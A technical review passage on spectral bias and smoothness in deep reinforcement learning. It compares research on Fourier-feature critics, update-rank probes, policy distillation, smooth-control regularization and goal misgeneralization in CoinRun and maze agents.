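Yang and colleagues found that value networks underfit their toy problem because they were trained for too few steps. They then tested Fourier features on eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite, in which agents move simulated bodies such as a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. Their agents used the actor-critic algorithm SAC, with Fourier features in the first layer of both actor and critic, and had no more parameters than plain agents. The Fourier agents learned faster than plain agents on the more complex tasks and did about as well on the simpler ones.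 The benefit tended to grow with the number of observation coordinates. Tests with DDPG, an older actor-critic algorithm, showed the same trend.

If the problem is a shortage of training steps, a network that fits faster should need fewer of them. Fourier agents matched plain agents while using a quarter as many training steps per unit of experience on a walker task, and a sixth as many on Quadruped-run, in which a four-legged robot runs. On Quadruped-run, using fewer steps shortened training time by 32%.

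The reverse test, which gave a plain network extra training steps, had mixed results. The extra steps should help the network catch up, and they did on Walker-run, but they made training collapse on Quadruped-run. Too few steps is therefore not the whole problem on Quadruped-run, since more training on inaccurate targets can do harm.

They also removed the target network, the slowly updated copy of the critic from which SAC computes its targets. Without it, every change to the critic immediately changes its own targets. Plain agents then learned nothing on any of the eight tasks. Fourier agents kept their usual performance on two tasks, did worse but still learned on three, and failed on Hopper-hop, Humanoid-run and Acrobot-swingup. These results are in the paper's appendix, but the main text mentions only minor losses on seven of the eight tasks.

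On the toy problem, the Fourier network's estimates were off by a large constant when it used a target network, and the offset disappeared without one. This agrees with the result on the ring of 20 states, where 99% of a constant error remained after each refresh of the target network.

Yang and colleagues attribute the improved stability to locality, since a step that hardly affects neighbouring states hardly disturbs their targets. Li and Pathak prove a similar result for their two-layer network, which converges without a target network if the agent visits all state-action pairs equally often and $\sigma$ is large enough. By their formula, $\sigma$ has to be at least about 49 when there are 1,000 other pairs at least 0.1 away and the discount factor is 0.99.

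On the control suite, Yang and colleagues got the best results with bandwidths between 0.0001 and 0.003, which put the standard deviation of the weights below 0.002. A network initialized with such small weights is far from local, so locality cannot explain why early training was stable. Li and Pathak note the same mismatch between the locality explanation and their own experiments, where small values of $\sigma$ worked best.

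Such low bandwidths are also hard to reconcile with the underfitting account. On the toy problem, Yang and colleagues used bandwidths from 1 to 5, and larger ones recovered sharper detail. In their Walker-run critic, a typical wave initially completes about 0.00002 of a cycle when one input coordinate changes by 1. Li and Pathak start at 0.001 of a cycle for the walker, about 60 times as high, even though they want low frequencies.

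### The case for noise

A temporal-difference target can be wrong because transitions are random, the agent has seen few samples, or the critic misestimates the next state's value. When the critic fits such an error, the error spreads to the targets for earlier states. Li and Pathak argue that these errors vary faster from input to input than the true values do. A network that is slow to fit high frequencies should therefore learn the values and leave out most of the errors. They start from the same kernel theory as Yang and colleagues, but think a ReLU network's learning speed falls too slowly with frequency to keep the errors out.

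To demonstrate the filter, Li and Pathak added noise to the optimal Q-function of a small gridworld and trained two networks on the result. The plain network fitted much of the noise, while the Fourier network recovered the original function almost perfectly. This shows that the filter works on rapidly varying noise, but not that an agent's own errors vary rapidly. Some errors in TD learning are very smooth, such as the constant offset on the ring, and Li and Pathak acknowledge that the method does not help when noise and signal have similar frequencies.

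Their benchmark results resemble those of Yang and colleagues. With SAC and $\sigma$ of 0.001 or 0.01, Fourier agents did clearly better than plain agents on six of eight control suite tasks and slightly better on the other two. The Fourier agents were also more robust than the plain ones to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 30 in the training targets. They learned without a target network on most tasks, but not on the humanoid.

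If overfitting to noise is the problem, other methods that reduce overfitting should also help. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, both improved plain agents on most tasks, but weight decay lowered performance on two. Fourier features ranked near the top throughout.

Results from camera images are less consistent. Li and Pathak found much larger gains on four image-based tasks than on the tasks with joint angles and speeds. Yang and colleagues, who started from a different base algorithm, found about the same average performance as an ordinary image network, with less variation between runs. In both designs the Fourier features depend on a pixel's colour, not its position, so the theory about nearby states applies only loosely.

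Li and Pathak also studied runaway value estimates in a gridworld with 256 states, where the true Q-values average around 15. The estimates from plain networks climbed to many times that level while the agents' returns fell. Those from Fourier networks settled near the right values or climbed much less. This shows that plain critics can amplify their own errors, but either noise or interference between states could drive the growth, and the experiment does not separate the two.

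The same paper contains a clear case of underfitting in a 64-by-64 gridworld, where a quarter of the squares are lava, a tenth are walls, and each move has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. Li and Pathak trained networks directly on the true optimal Q-values, so the targets had no noise. A plain network with three layers of 256 units blurred the values of neighbouring squares together so badly that an agent could not follow the narrow corridors between the lava. A Fourier network with $\sigma=3$ and the same number of parameters and training steps reproduced the values exactly.

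Both papers find that a plain network can miss real detail when its targets are exact. They disagree about whether missing detail or fitting noise is the bigger problem on benchmarks, where the targets are noisy and the right amount of detail is unknown. Li and Pathak recommend high bandwidths for gridworlds and for networks that predict an environment's dynamics, since a dynamics model learns from observed transitions rather than from its own estimates.

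Brellmann and colleagues gave networks Fourier features that stayed fixed during training. They also tested a light version that uses waves in each state variable separately, so the number of features grows only linearly with the number of variables. On a version of the toy problem, plain networks underfit, and Fourier features restored the high frequencies. With DQN on four small control tasks, both kinds of features sped up learning on three and did no harm on the fourth. On Mountain Car, the plain agents never converged to the best policy, and Fourier features considerably raised the final return. This is one of the few benchmark results in which the features changed the agent's final behaviour as well as its learning speed.

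On three of the four tasks, the estimated maximum steepness of the Q-value was lower in networks with the full set of Fourier features than in plain networks. Adding higher frequencies to the light version also tended to lower this estimate, most clearly on Mountain Car and Lunar Lander. A network that receives rapid waves as inputs may not need large weights to produce detail. On most tasks, raising the highest frequency increased returns up to a point and then reduced them.

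### Frequencies that rise during training

Both sides of the dispute had mainly reported starting frequencies and final returns. In *Frequency and Generalisation of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) measured the frequencies after training. They used both published designs in the critics of SAC agents, tested a range of bandwidths on Hopper-hop, Walker-run and Quadruped-run, and reproduced the faster learning reported by the two earlier groups.

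The weights generally grew to a similar scale, equivalent to a bandwidth of about 2, regardless of the initial bandwidth. For a critic that started at 0.001, this was about a 2,000-fold increase. The exceptions were critics with very high initial bandwidths, which performed badly. Among lower initial bandwidths, the exact value made little difference to returns early in training, although Yang and colleagues had advised choosing it carefully for each task.

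Li and Pathak had already seen signs of this. In their main text, they say the spread of the weights stays close to its initial value, but their appendix shows it rising from 0.001 or 0.003 to about 0.1, and reaching about 0.5 on image tasks. They argue that even a spread of about 0.1 should favour low frequencies more than a plain network does.

The optimizer may explain why the starting point matters so little. Li and Pathak trained with Adam, which early in training moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. Their learning rate was 0.0001, so about ten steps in the same direction can move a weight by its initial spread of 0.001, and the agents train for hundreds of thousands of steps.

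Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute most of the rise in frequency to the general growth of weights in deep reinforcement learning. Doubling the weights of a ReLU layer without offsets doubles its outputs but doesn't move the places where their slope changes, so the features keep their shape. In a sine layer, doubling the weights doubles every frequency, so the frequencies of a Fourier critic's features rise steadily as its weights grow.

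Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a low threshold for high frequency, counting any feature that goes through more than a quarter of a wave across a batch of the agent's experience. The waves in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment had up to 50 cycles. The frequency of the features can also differ from that of the value function, because later layers can combine slow features into faster functions.

Still, these measurements rule out the simplest version of each account. The features' frequencies rise from their low initial values, so the features cannot act as a fixed low-frequency filter throughout training. If missing detail were the only problem, the critic should benefit from starting with high frequencies, but it does not. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that low frequencies may be crucial early on, even though the final value function has high ones. This would make sense if the targets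 are mostly wrong at first and improve later. Li and Pathak had offered a similar explanation for the rise in frequency in their own networks.

Li and Pathak provide some further evidence from an ablation in which they kept the waves fixed at their initial values. Agents learned more slowly on all four tasks, and the gap grew with the number of input coordinates. If low frequencies alone produced the benefit, freezing them should have preserved it. Another explanation, from Li and Pathak, is that random waves rarely suit a task with many coordinates, so training has to find better directions. Both explanations imply that part of the gain comes from changing the waves during training.

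Yang and colleagues found that Fourier critics had smaller value errors than plain critics, especially early in training. They attribute this in one place to lower variance when data are sparse, which is close to Li and Pathak's account, and in another to faster fitting when there have been few training steps. Early in training there are few data and few steps, so comparing errors over time cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by holding the frequencies low for different lengths of time and independently varying the noise in the targets.

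### Fragile policies

In a small demonstration, Mavor-Parker and colleagues divided Mountain Car's state space into a checkerboard and trained two networks, one with sines in every layer and one with ReLUs, on the true values of alternate squares. The sine network was accurate on those squares but poor on the others, where the ReLU network did much better. The researchers did not tune the sine network, and they tested sines only in every layer at once, so the demonstration illustrates a risk of high frequencies but does not measure how common the problem is.

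They then tested trained agents on all eight control tasks with Gaussian noise added to the observations. The agents had trained without such noise. For each task they chose a low noise level that had little effect, a medium level that hurt performance but left the policy useful, and a high level at which no agent did better than an untrained one. On Quadruped-run with medium noise, agents with Fourier critics had a return of about 300 after 500,000 steps, compared with over 500 for agents with ReLU critics. Fourier agents did worse on four of the eight tasks by the paper's count, although its list names five.

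This noise affects the inputs of a trained agent, whereas the noise in Li and Pathak's argument affects the targets during training. A critic could filter out target noise and still lead to a policy that is sensitive to input noise, so the fragile policies do not refute the claim that low-frequency features filter target noise.

To explain the fragility, Mavor-Parker and colleagues compared the features before and after adding medium noise. Averaged over the eight tasks, the noise moved the Fourier features 3.33 times as far as the ReLU features. This ratio is hard to interpret because a sine is always between −1 and 1, while the output of a ReLU layer can be any size. Halving a ReLU layer's weights and offsets and doubling the next layer's weights would halve the distance without changing the network's output. They also measured the angle between the features with and without noise, which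 does not depend on scale. This angle grew faster during training for the Fourier features, so they probably are more sensitive to noise.

How the critic's features affect the policy is less clear. Every agent in these tests had a plain ReLU network as its actor, and a trained SAC agent chooses its actions with the actor alone, so the noise never passes through a Fourier layer when the agent acts. The actor must have become sensitive to noise during training, when it learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. If the action the critic rates highest changes sharply between similar observations, the actor will tend to learn those changes. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison measured the critic's features, not how sharply the actors responded.

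Weight decay recovered part of the lost performance. It discourages large weights, which in a Fourier layer correspond to high frequencies. Fourier agents with weight decay did about as well under medium noise, over three tasks combined, as ReLU agents without it. But weight decay also helped the ReLU agents, so a gap remained. It reduced the movement of the Fourier features from 3.33 to 2.10 times that of ReLU features without weight decay, and reduced the movement of the ReLU features to 0.27 times the same baseline.

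This conflicts with the results of Brellmann and colleagues, whose Fourier networks were mostly smoother than plain ones. Their waves were fixed and their inputs had a limited range, so the frequencies could not grow with the weights. That may explain the difference, in which case the fragility comes from letting the frequencies grow unchecked rather than from Fourier features in general. This is only a guess, because the tasks, algorithms and measures of smoothness also differed.

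### Critic, actor or both

The two groups disagree about frequencies, but both found that the gain from Fourier features in SAC comes from the critic. Yang and colleagues found that using the features in the critic alone worked as well as using them in both networks, while an agent with them only in the actor performed about as well as one without them. Li and Pathak found the same on a walker and a quadruped. Similarly, SimBa agents gained more from a larger critic than from a larger actor.

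Li and Pathak found no consistent gain, however, when they tested Fourier features on four tasks with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Their best version used Fourier features only in the critic, and it beat plain PPO on one task and equalled it on the other three. They explain that PPO learns mostly from returns the agent has actually received, so errors in the critic matter less.

Brellmann and colleagues, by contrast, report considerable gains for PPO on all five tasks they tried. Unlike Li and Pathak, they used fixed waves on normalized inputs and retuned the learning rate for the Fourier agents. Any of these choices could explain why the results differ. Their comparison does not separate the effect of Fourier features in the actor from the effect in the critic.

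Fourier features can help actors a great deal when the actors learn from demonstrations instead of from a critic. In *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning*, the policies control robot arms and observe a scene as a cloud of points in space. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, Fourier features raised the success rate of one design from 13% to 34%. On four tasks with a real robot, they raised the average score from 14.8% to 40.2%. The gain was smallest on folding, the task that needed the least precision.

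| Source | Training method | Where Fourier features helped |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | SAC | Critic; none from the actor alone |
| Li and Pathak | SAC | Critic; none from the actor alone |
| Li and Pathak | PPO | Critic, on one task of four |
| Brellmann and colleagues | PPO | Gain on all five tasks; networks not separated |
| *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* | Imitation | Policy network; there is no critic |

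The difference may be due to the quality of the actor's training signal. Human demonstrations can show exactly when to insert a peg and when to reposition it, which gives the policy network a sharp boundary to learn. A SAC actor learns from its critic, so if the critic is too smooth to distinguish two situations, the actor doesn't benefit from being able to tell them apart. The type of input could also matter, because the robots observed point positions that differed by centimetres, whereas the SAC agents observed joint angles and speeds.

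Even in the robot tasks, Fourier features did more than help policies capture fine detail. The researchers added random jitter with a standard deviation of 5 cm to the points during training and testing, which removed the fine geometry. Fourier policies still succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 13% for plain policies on clean points. Roughly half of the gain therefore remained, and the researchers suspect that the features also make the network easier to train. If the same is true of critics, some of the gain on control tasks may be unrelated to underfitting or noise.

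The choice of waves also made a large difference. On eight of the kitchen tasks, the success rate was 41% with fixed, logarithmically spaced wavelengths, 24% with randomly drawn waves and about 18% without Fourier features. But Li and Pathak found that randomly drawn waves beat logarithmically spaced ones for SAC. The number of inputs may explain the difference, since one set of wavelengths can cover the three coordinates of space well, while a robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, and the useful directions may combine many of them.

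### Related designs since 2024

Targets in reinforcement learning keep changing, so it matters whether a network can keep learning. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, studied this with image classifiers trained on a sequence of tasks. Networks with Fourier features only in the first layer, like the value networks above, gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, while networks with a sine and a cosine in every layer kept it.

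They explain that when a sine is near a peak, and so responds weakly to its input, the matching cosine is nearly linear, and vice versa. Some units in each layer therefore always pass on a useful gradient. Without regularization, these networks also tended to overfit, but they tolerated much stronger regularization than ReLU networks and then did better on new images. This agrees with the partial success of weight decay in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' tests, although the classifiers had no critic and did not generate their own training targets.

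*Beyond ReLU* (Yazdannik, Tayefi and Sanisales, 2025) uses Chebyshev polynomials instead of Fourier features in a deep Q-learning agent. The polynomial of degree $n$ is $T_n(x)=\cos(n\arccos x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. It is a cosine of a stretched coordinate, and it varies faster at higher degrees. The agent computes all the polynomials up to degree 4, 6 or 8 for each state variable and passes their values to an ordinary ReLU network.

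The best degree depended on the task. On CartPole, the plain agent scored 250.5 on average, compared with 347.9 with degree 4 and 144.0 with degree 8. On Mountain Car, the agent scored about −112 with each of the three degrees and solved the task in fewer than 600 episodes, while the plain agent scored −132.3 and needed more than 1,600. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, it scored −85.5 with degree 8 and the plain agent scored −86.0, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

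Yazdannik and colleagues explain these results by combining the two sides of the dispute. They argue that the degree must be high enough to represent the true value function but low enough not to fit the noise in the targets, so CartPole needs few frequencies and Acrobot needs many. The scores loosely fit this explanation, but each setting had only three runs, and the researchers did not measure the frequencies of the value functions or the noise. The best CartPole agents also scored far below the maximum of 500, so the comparison may partly reflect how well the learning rate and other settings suited each network.

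*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) uses a critic that applies Fourier features, in the form of fixed random cosines, to a representation the agent learns from experience. One version also adds a bonus for exploring uncertain states. The experiments compare both versions with ordinary SAC, so they mainly test the agent's representation and exploration. An improvement over SAC would not by itself show whether SAC's critic was too smooth or too noisy.

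## Probes of trained value and policy networks

Most agents use ordinary networks without Fourier features, and researchers can probe these after training to measure how smooth their value functions and policies have become. A probe alone cannot show whether the network's design, the learning algorithm or the data produced the result, because all three shape the same parameters. The more informative studies therefore change one of the three and measure again.

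### How far one update spreads

Lyle and colleagues measured how strongly a training step on one state affects the values of others. They sampled $k$ transitions from an agent's stored experience. For each transition $i$ they took one training step from the agent's current parameters $\theta$, which gave new parameters $\theta_i$, and recorded the change at every sampled state $x_j$:

$$A_{ij}=V_{\theta_i}(x_j)-V_\theta(x_j).$$

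The update rank is the number of singular values of this matrix that exceed a tenth of the largest one. In a table, each step changes the estimate for only one state, so the update rank is $k$ if the errors are of similar size. A network with a single parameter would have an update rank of 1. Two similar states whose kernel has eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 also have an update rank of 1 if their errors are equal in size. The smaller singular value then falls below the threshold, so the network counts as generalizing between the two states.

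The researchers trained DQN agents on Atari video games and computed the update rank at intervals. In games with frequent rewards, the rank rose well above that of an untrained network within about five million frames, and the update matrices came to resemble those of a table. Agents trained without reward kept a low update rank. Since they used the same network and algorithm, TD learning does not raise the rank by itself. The increase seems to require targets that vary from state to state, which agrees with the theory that TD learning fits non-smooth patterns early.

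Lyle and colleagues then compared critics with actors on ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. PPO's actor and critic share most of their layers, while a related algorithm, DAAC, keeps them separate. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank in every game early in training, and often throughout. The actors started with the lowest ranks and overtook DAAC's critic only later, if at all.

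Part of this gap may come from how the changes were measured. A value can go up or down, so the critic's matrix has positive and negative entries. The actor's matrix contains the sizes of the changes in its action probabilities, which are never negative. The lack of negative entries can by itself lower the update rank. A 100-by-100 matrix of independent random numbers between −1 and 1 has an update rank of about 87, but with numbers between 0 and 1 the rank is below 10, because one singular value is much larger than the others.

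Comparing two actors avoids this problem. In several games, including bigfish, heist and miner, DAAC's actor had a clearly lower update rank early in training than PPO's actor, which shares its layers with the critic. This is better evidence that learning values makes a network treat states separately.

### Rough targets or the demands of value prediction

Lyle and colleagues also trained networks on high-frequency waves before training them on a value function. These networks then interpolated badly between the states in the training set, so rough early targets can harm interpolation even after later training. But the researchers chose the waves, so the experiment does not show that a real agent's early targets are rough enough to have the same effect.

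A critic may also need to separate states to predict values accurately. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, while the value depends on how many parts are left, which differs from level to level. An accurate critic must therefore carry information about the level, whichever algorithm trains it. Features that hold only the value would be useless to the actor, since they do not reveal whether the part is defective.

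To see whether trained networks differ in this way, Garcin and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a network's internal features and other quantities, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They trained PPO on ProcGen with shared layers and with separate networks. Separating the networks changed the information as follows:

| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
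|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic became more specific to the training levels and the actor less so. This matches the difference in update rank, but the assembly-line argument also explains it without moving targets. Both causes could contribute, and neither probe separates them.

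The value information in the actor's features rose by 37% even though the separate actor no longer learned to predict values. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor extracted about the same fraction of the available value information as before. The observations now contained more information about value, because the separate critic had influenced which states the policy visited. Measuring only the actor's features would have made this change in the data look like a change in the network.

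### Copying a policy into a new network

If TD learning causes a network to generalize poorly, a fresh network trained to imitate the finished agent should generalize better. Policy distillation trains such a network on the agent's recorded behaviour, so its targets stay fixed.

Lyle and colleagues trained student networks to copy teachers that had trained for 50 million frames on four Atari games. Students that imitated the teacher's actions matched or nearly matched its score in three of the four games. They also changed their actions less than the teachers did when the researchers added noise to the observations or blended two observations together. Students that reproduced the teacher's Q-values were also more robust than the teachers, but by a smaller margin. The same kind of network can therefore represent smoother versions of the teachers' policies, so some of the roughness came from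 how the teachers had trained.

Generalizing to new levels is harder than tolerating noise. On ProcGen, Lyle and colleagues report that students distilled from PPO agents did significantly better than their teachers on new levels in five games: bigfish, caveflyer, chaser, climber and bossfight. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes these experiments more cautiously, reporting that distillation slightly reduced the gap between training and new levels in most games, but not in maze, and that the effect was mixed where the gap was large. Lyle calls the method "not a panacea" and warns that update rank, measured on training levels, may not predict behaviour on levels that look very different.

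*Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) reports average scores for ProcGen. Its teachers scored 7.07 on training levels and 5.07 on new ones. One group of students scored 0.95 times as much as the teachers on training levels and 1.04 times as much on new levels (interval 0.98 to 1.08). The gap between training and new levels therefore shrank from 2.0 points to about 1.4, but more than half of that change came from lower training scores. A less successful group scored 0.62 times as much as the teachers on training levels and 0.72 times as much on new ones, so these students generalized better relative to their training performance but were much worse agents.

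Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the theory about TD learning explains the benefit of distillation only indirectly. They tested two other influences, the number of students and the variety of their data. Their main task was a grid of four rooms whose layout changes between episodes, where the teacher scored 0.92 on training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. In one comparison, a single student scored 0.72 on new layouts, no better than the teacher, but averaging the outputs of ten students raised the score to 0.84. Students also did better when their data covered a wider range of states.

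The effect of data was larger in a simpler task, where a robot arm reaches for a target and its shoulder can sit at any angle around the target. Students trained on two shoulder angles scored 0.39 on new angles, those trained on four scored 0.78, and those trained on eight scored 1.11. None of these students used TD learning, and all scored nearly the same on their training angles. Poor generalization after training is therefore weak evidence against TD learning unless the methods being compared were trained on the same data.

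### Policies that jitter

In continuous control, where an action is a number such as a motor's force, trained policies often produce abruptly changing actions despite the networks' bias toward smooth functions. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) found this even in a very simple task. The agent observes the error $s$ between a target and a current value, and its action $a$ changes the current value by $a$. The ideal policy is $a=s$, a straight line that removes the error in one step. The agents instead learned something close to a switch, with a large positive action for positive errors and a large negative action for negative ones.

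If such a switch can output only 1 or −1 and the error starts at 0.3, the first action overshoots to −0.7 and the next returns the error to 0.3. The action then changes sign at every step, which is as fast as it can alternate, even though the policy has only a single jump as a function of the observation. Jitter therefore doesn't show that the network computes a high-frequency function of its input. Even the jump is mostly low-frequency, since the lowest-frequency sine wave in a square wave carries 81% of its power.

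A network can produce the jump with one large weight. Many policies pass their output through a tanh function to keep the action within limits. If the action is $\tanh(ws)$, where $s$ is the error, an error of 0.1 gives an action of about 0.1 when $w=1$ and 0.9999 when $w=50$.

A smooth critic can push the actor toward such weights. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error after the move, and ignore later rewards. The true Q-function is then

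$$Q(s,a)=-(s-a)^2=2as-a^2-s^2,$$

and its maximum is at $a=s$. If the critic has learned the term $2as$ but only a fraction $c$ of the curvature $-a^2$, its maximum moves to $a=s/c$, up to the limits of the action. With $c=0.1$ the policy is ten times too steep. A critic with no curvature in $a$ at all always favours one of the extremes, however smooth it is. Mysore and colleagues did not examine their critics, so this is only a possible cause of what they saw.

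Rewards often give the agent no reason to avoid switching between extreme actions. If the reward ignores energy use and wear, a policy that alternates between full power in both directions can earn as much as a gentle one. Sometimes the extremes are optimal. The fastest way to move a block one metre, starting and ending at rest, with an acceleration of at most 1 m/s², is to accelerate fully for one second and then brake fully for one second. Control engineers call this bang-bang control. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) replaced the continuous range of actions with a choice between the two extremes and found that such policies could solve standard continuous-control tasks, so extreme actions on these tasks are not evidence that learning went wrong.

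In the tracking task of Mysore and colleagues, the ideal policy is known to be a straight line, so a jittery policy is a failure of training. On most benchmarks nobody knows the optimal policy, so a recording of the actions is not enough to tell a good solution from a poor one.

### Training policies to be smooth

Mysore and colleagues tested a remedy called CAPS, which subtracts two penalties from the actor's objective:

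$$J-\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\|-\lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|.$$

Here $\bar s_t$ is the state $s_t$ with a little random noise. The $\lambda_T$ term makes the policy smooth along transitions, and the $\lambda_S$ term makes it smooth in the observations. On the tracking task, an agent with the same network came much closer to the straight line when trained with CAPS. The network could therefore represent a smooth policy, but training with the ordinary objective had not produced one.

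To compare policies on harder tasks, the researchers broke the actions over time into waves and averaged the waves' frequencies multiplied by their amplitudes. A lower score means smoother control. These are their results for Pendulum, with 11 agents per setting and scores multiplied by 1,000:

| Algorithm | Return without CAPS | Return with CAPS | Score without CAPS | Score with CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
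| DDPG | −146 | −188 | 47.6 | 7.1 |
| TD3 | −153 | −173 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| SAC | −140 | −166 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO | −669 | −590 | 9.3 | 8.1 |

DDPG and TD3 agents, whose actors learn a single action per state, jittered about five times as much as SAC agents with similar returns. SAC and PPO train policies that sample actions from a distribution, and Mysore and colleagues suspect that their better exploration leads to smoother control. PPO had barely learned the task, however, so its score is weak evidence. CAPS lowered the return of the three successful algorithms, which suggests that abrupt actions yield slightly higher returns on Pendulum.

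Halving every action halves the score without making the policy any less abrupt. CAPS also makes actions smaller, which may explain some of the improvement without any change in their frequencies.

On a real quadrotor drone, controllers trained with CAPS and a simpler reward drew 4.9 amps in flight, compared with 22.9 for the best earlier controller, which had trained in simulation with a carefully designed reward. The CAPS controllers had a larger tracking error, at 9.3 degrees per second compared with 5.2, but it was still acceptable for flying. The earlier controller's jitter score rose from 3.2 in simulation to 4.3 in flight, so the change of environment added some jitter, but most of it was already present in simulation.

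Mysore and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler solution in the tracking task by applying several filters to a trained policy's motor commands. Some filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and one led to a complete loss of control. The policy had learned how the system responds to its actions, and the filters changed that response. Training with the filter in place also failed on the drone, even when the agent could observe its recent history.

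The evidence is less clear on which penalty matters more. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes smoothness over time as having the stronger effect in the CAPS experiments. On the drone, however, the penalty for smoothness in the observations gave the better score when used alone, 0.37 compared with 1.10, but it also nearly doubled the tracking error, to 14.9 degrees per second. A policy that reacts weakly to its observations is smooth but follows the pilot's commands poorly.

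### The coin or the end of the level

Probes can also show which of two equally rewarded features an agent has learned to follow. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) used CoinRun, a ProcGen game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always against the wall at the right end, so getting the coin and going to the right end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

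A common explanation is that going right is a simpler rule than going to the coin. The compression formula of Marty and colleagues, $L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$, predicts when the agent will learn the simpler rule. It adds a rule's length $L$ to its error $D$ multiplied by the number of training levels $N$, and favors the rule with the lower total. If the coin is always at the end of the level, both rules fit the training data equally well, so $D$ is the same for both and the formula favors the shorter rule for any $N$. If the coin is sometimes elsewhere, going right produces errors, and with enough levels these outweigh its shorter length.

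Later experiments agree with both halves of this prediction. *CoinRun* (2023) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with the coin at the right end, and they still misgeneralized. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) kept the network and algorithm the same but made a small change to the data, placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent went for coins anywhere in a level. *CoinRun* also describes an algorithm that continued to learn on levels where the coin had been moved, without reward information from them, and pursued the coin correctly.

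The formula does not determine which rule is shorter. Either could count as simple, since "go right" does not require recognizing the coin, and "go to the coin" targets a distinctive object. Calling "go right" simpler only because agents learned it restates the result. Simplicity can explain the choice when researchers fix a measure of it beforehand and use that measure to predict which rule agents will learn in a new case.

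Langosco and colleagues also observed cases in which an agent's actor behaved as if it had one goal while the critic's values matched another. This can happen because the two networks have different things to learn. In CoinRun, values rise as the reward gets closer, so the critic has to detect how near the reward is, using the coin, the wall or some other cue. The actor can simply move right and avoid obstacles.

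On a level with the coin in the middle, the critic may respond to the coin while the actor runs past it. A trained PPO agent selects actions using only the actor, so the critic's response does not change its behavior. A claim that "the agent" prefers the simpler feature should therefore specify which network it describes. Always going right is a simple policy for an actor, but a critic that always output the same value would be useless.

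### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents tended to choose the gem, so they appeared to follow colour over shape. Simplicity seems to explain this well, because each pixel carries colour, while a network has to combine many pixels to recognize a shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and repeated the training with other random seeds, which determine the network's initial parameters, among other things. Changing the seed alone could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. The study traced the preference to the colour channel the agent had learned to use to detect its goal. Yellow on a screen combines red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow object during training using either channel.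 An agent that relies on the green channel can detect the yellow gem but hardly detects the red line, so it will seem to prefer colour. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect both objects and may choose by shape.

The network design, algorithm and task were the same for every seed, so a fixed ranking in which colour is simpler than shape cannot explain why one agent chose the gem and another the line. The ranking might explain why one choice is more common across many seeds, but "bright in one channel" describes what these agents learned better than "yellow" does. Researchers could test this description by training agents with a pure green goal. Agents could detect it only through the green channel, so they should ignore a red line much more consistently than they do after training on yellow.

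## Comparisons across tasks: which reward functions deep reinforcement learning can realize

Two reward functions can contain the same numbers and still have very different optimal policies. Suppose that 20 states form a ring and that an agent can step left, step right or stay. The agent collects the reward of the state it is in, and the discount factor is 0.9. The block reward puts +1 on states 0 to 9 and −1 on states 10 to 19. The alternating reward puts +1 on the even-numbered states and −1 on the odd-numbered ones. Both belong to one orbit because each is a rearrangement of the same 20 numbers.

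### Blocks and alternation

For the block reward, it is optimal to step right in states 15 to 19 and 0 to 4, and to step left in states 5 to 14. The agent leaves the −1 block by the shorter route and then moves back and forth between states 4 and 5, collecting +1 at every step. This policy changes its action only twice around the ring. For the alternating reward, the agent must stay in every even state and move in every odd one, so any optimal policy changes its action between every pair of neighbours, 20 times in all.

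The best action beats the next best by about the same margin under both rewards. With the alternating reward, staying is better than moving by 1.8 in even states and worse by 1.8 in odd ones. With the block reward, the margin is 1.2 to 1.8 wherever the choice matters. The frequency differs, however. In the alternating case, the advantage of staying is a wave with ten cycles, the highest frequency that 20 states allow, and the output of a network that has fitted only slower waves doesn't indicate which action is better.

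A network that receives the position as a smooth input should therefore learn the block reward sooner. How much sooner depends on the training method. With the kernel assumed earlier for such a ring, the ten-cycle wave takes 100 times as many steps as the one-cycle wave when the targets are fixed, but only about ten times as many under TD learning if the agent chooses among its three actions at random. These ratios come from calculations, not experiments with trained agents. The advantage of the block reward also depends on the observations. If one of the inputs were 1 in even states and 0 in odd ones, the alternating reward would be easy to learn.

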